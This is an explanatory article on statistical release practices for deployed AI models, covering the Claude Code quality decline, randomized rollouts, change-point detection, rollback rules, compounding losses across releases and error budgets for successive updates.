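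InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, who is outside Anthropic, analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong, and that some users felt "gaslit" and canceled their subscriptions. Changes in a model's behavior, such as how often it reads a file before editing it, can be visible well before anyone can measure a change in success.

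The instruction to write less is the hardest case for a conventional release process. It passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, found a drop of 3%. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably would take about 3,000 graded tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic also released the instruction together with Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing that week's Claude Code with the previous week's would have attributed the effects of both to the model.

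Randomly assigning users to each change separately solves most of this. Uber runs each feature as its own rollout, even when several run at the same time. Suppose half of users get change A, and a separate random draw decides which half get change B. Change B is then equally common among people with and without A, so it doesn't bias the comparison for A. A company still has to check the combinations, because Anthropic found that the instruction caused damage in combination with other prompt changes.

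Besides the gradual rollouts and soak periods mentioned earlier, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt. The gradual rollouts are probably the most valuable of these measures if they include a randomly chosen control group. Without a control group, a soak period gives engineers more time to look at complaints, but they may again take those complaints for normal variation.

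### When the data change

Live performance can also fall when nobody has changed the model, for example because a new programming library becomes popular or a bug starts cutting off the ends of users' messages. Keeping a control group on the old version helps engineers tell these problems apart from a bad release. The release is the likely cause if only the new version gets worse, but if both versions get worse together, engineers should look at the requests or the shared servers.

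After full release there is usually no control group, so the company has to compare current results with past ones. Xie recommends change-point detection, which looks for a lasting shift in a stream of scores. One classic version keeps a running total. If 20% of answers normally fail and the company worries about 24%, each failure adds 0.78 to the total and each success subtracts 0.22, but the total never goes below zero. At the normal failure rate, the total tends to fall back toward zero. If the alarm is set at 40 and there are 5,000 independent ratings a day, a rise to 24% triggers it in about 10 hours and a rise to 30% in under three, while false alarms come only once every few years. Xie lists possible responses to a detected change, including human review, a fallback system and suspension of one feature.

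*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* gives explicit response rules for models that a company retrains on recent data. The system retrains only if a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the labels (the correct answers) in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If drift appears but either of the other conditions fails, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

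A retrained model first gets 20% of traffic and then all of it, while the old model keeps making predictions that users don't see. The system rolls back if the new model does worse than the old one by a set margin, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted data. After a rollback for corrupted data, the system blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a long time limit expires. After a rollback for poor performance, the block is shorter, and a severe fall in accuracy can end it early.

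The researchers tested the rules on 13 streams of data, such as electricity prices and insect sensor readings, with mixed results. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, simpler policies that retrained often did best. Removing the canary improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams, because the canary had rejected many new models that would have helped. Rollback is meant for failures such as subtly corrupted data. In a test of that failure, on a stream of 539,000 predictions worth one point each, the full system scored about 26,000 points below a policy that retrained every time it detected drift. On four streams, the full system beat each of three simple alternatives, but only when the penalty for retraining equaled that for dozens or hundreds of errors.

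Training a large language model costs far more than that, and its mistakes can be far worse than a wrong guess about electricity prices, so these results are no reason to drop canaries. They do show that a canary can delay the replacement of a deteriorating model. The full cycle of waiting for labels, retraining and testing took about 6,400 predictions, and when streams changed faster than that, the system couldn't finish adapting before the next change. For a staged rollout, the design's most useful feature is probably that it keeps the old model running in the background. If requests have changed, the old model may no longer perform well, and engineers can check this before they send everyone back to it.

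### Losses that add up over releases

Each rollout normally uses the current version as its baseline, so permitted losses can compound. If each release may lose up to 2% of the previous version's success rate (α = 0.02), ten releases can reduce success to 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, of its original level without any of them breaking the rule. At one release every six weeks, an 80% success rate could fall to 65% in about 14 months. With α = 0.05, ten releases can reduce success to 59.9% of its original level.

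Companies try to improve their models, so the main measure is unlikely to decline steadily. A steady decline is more plausible in measures that each release is only supposed not to harm. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this kind of decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed a series of updates to a diagnostic program, which was measured on detecting disease and on clearing healthy patients. Each update lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated between updates. A policy that compared each update with the last approved version let both measures fall well below where they started.

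Comparing every update with the original version prevents this, but if success has risen from 80% to 90%, an update that brings it back to 80% still passes. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates that first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, this policy did little better than approving everything. They instead compare each update with every version approved so far, so the best earlier version sets the standard and small losses can't accumulate.

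Comparing each release with a fixed reference also takes much less data than dividing the permitted loss among releases. To limit the total loss over ten releases to about 5%, a company could allow each one 0.5%, or 0.4 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small takes about 160,000 ratings per version. A comparison with the original can use the full limit of four percentage points every time, so it takes only about 1,600 ratings per version. But the company has to keep the reference version working and run it on current requests, at least in shadow traffic.

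That comparison can become too easy to pass. As requests change, an old model's score may fall from 80% to 72%, and a new model that scores 71% will look almost as good. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends also testing on a frozen set of important cases and past failures. The company reruns this set after any change to the model, the prompts or the documents the model consults. The set gradually becomes less typical of live use, but its standard doesn't fall with the old model's performance.

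### Errors that add up over releases

Even with a fixed reference, each test can approve a bad version by chance. If that chance is 5% and every proposed version is bad, the probability of at least one wrong approval is 40% after ten updates and 92% after 50. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, published in October, spread one error budget over an unlimited number of updates. If the total permitted risk is D, update number r may use

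6D / (π²r²)

These amounts never add up to more than D, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... approaches π²/6. With D at 5%, the limit on the chance of wrong approval is 3.0% for the first update, 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. For a simple comparison of success rates, the tenth update would need about two and a half times as many ratings as the first.

Sun and colleagues applied this to AI agents that analyze drug studies and A/B tests. A language model proposed one change to the agent in each of ten rounds. They tested every proposal on newly simulated studies with no true effect and compared it with the same fixed reference analysis. The target false positive rate was 5%. The rate stayed at or below 4.5% with these checks, but reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the A/B tests without them. One proposal was to check the A/B test results every day, which would have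 raised the false positive rate to 17%. After this proposal failed the checks, the model devised a rule that allowed early decisions only on very strong evidence.

The rule of approving any update that improved on the current version performed badly, because an agent that claims more effects finds more real ones but also more false ones. Reusing one set of test studies let bad versions through in 20% of the drug-study runs, since an update could do well on those studies and fail on others.

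A company releasing a chatbot can copy the schedule more easily than the guarantee. Sun and colleagues could simulate as many new studies as they needed and knew the right answer to each, while live ratings are scarce and sometimes wrong. Feng and colleagues' less strict budget limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, and the company gets its allowance back as old tests drop out of it. This keeps the tests from becoming ever harder to pass, but over enough years some bad approvals become likely. For a service that replaces its model every six weeks, the moving window is probably more practical for ordinary quality, with the stricter budget reserved for the few measures where one wrong approval would do serious harm.
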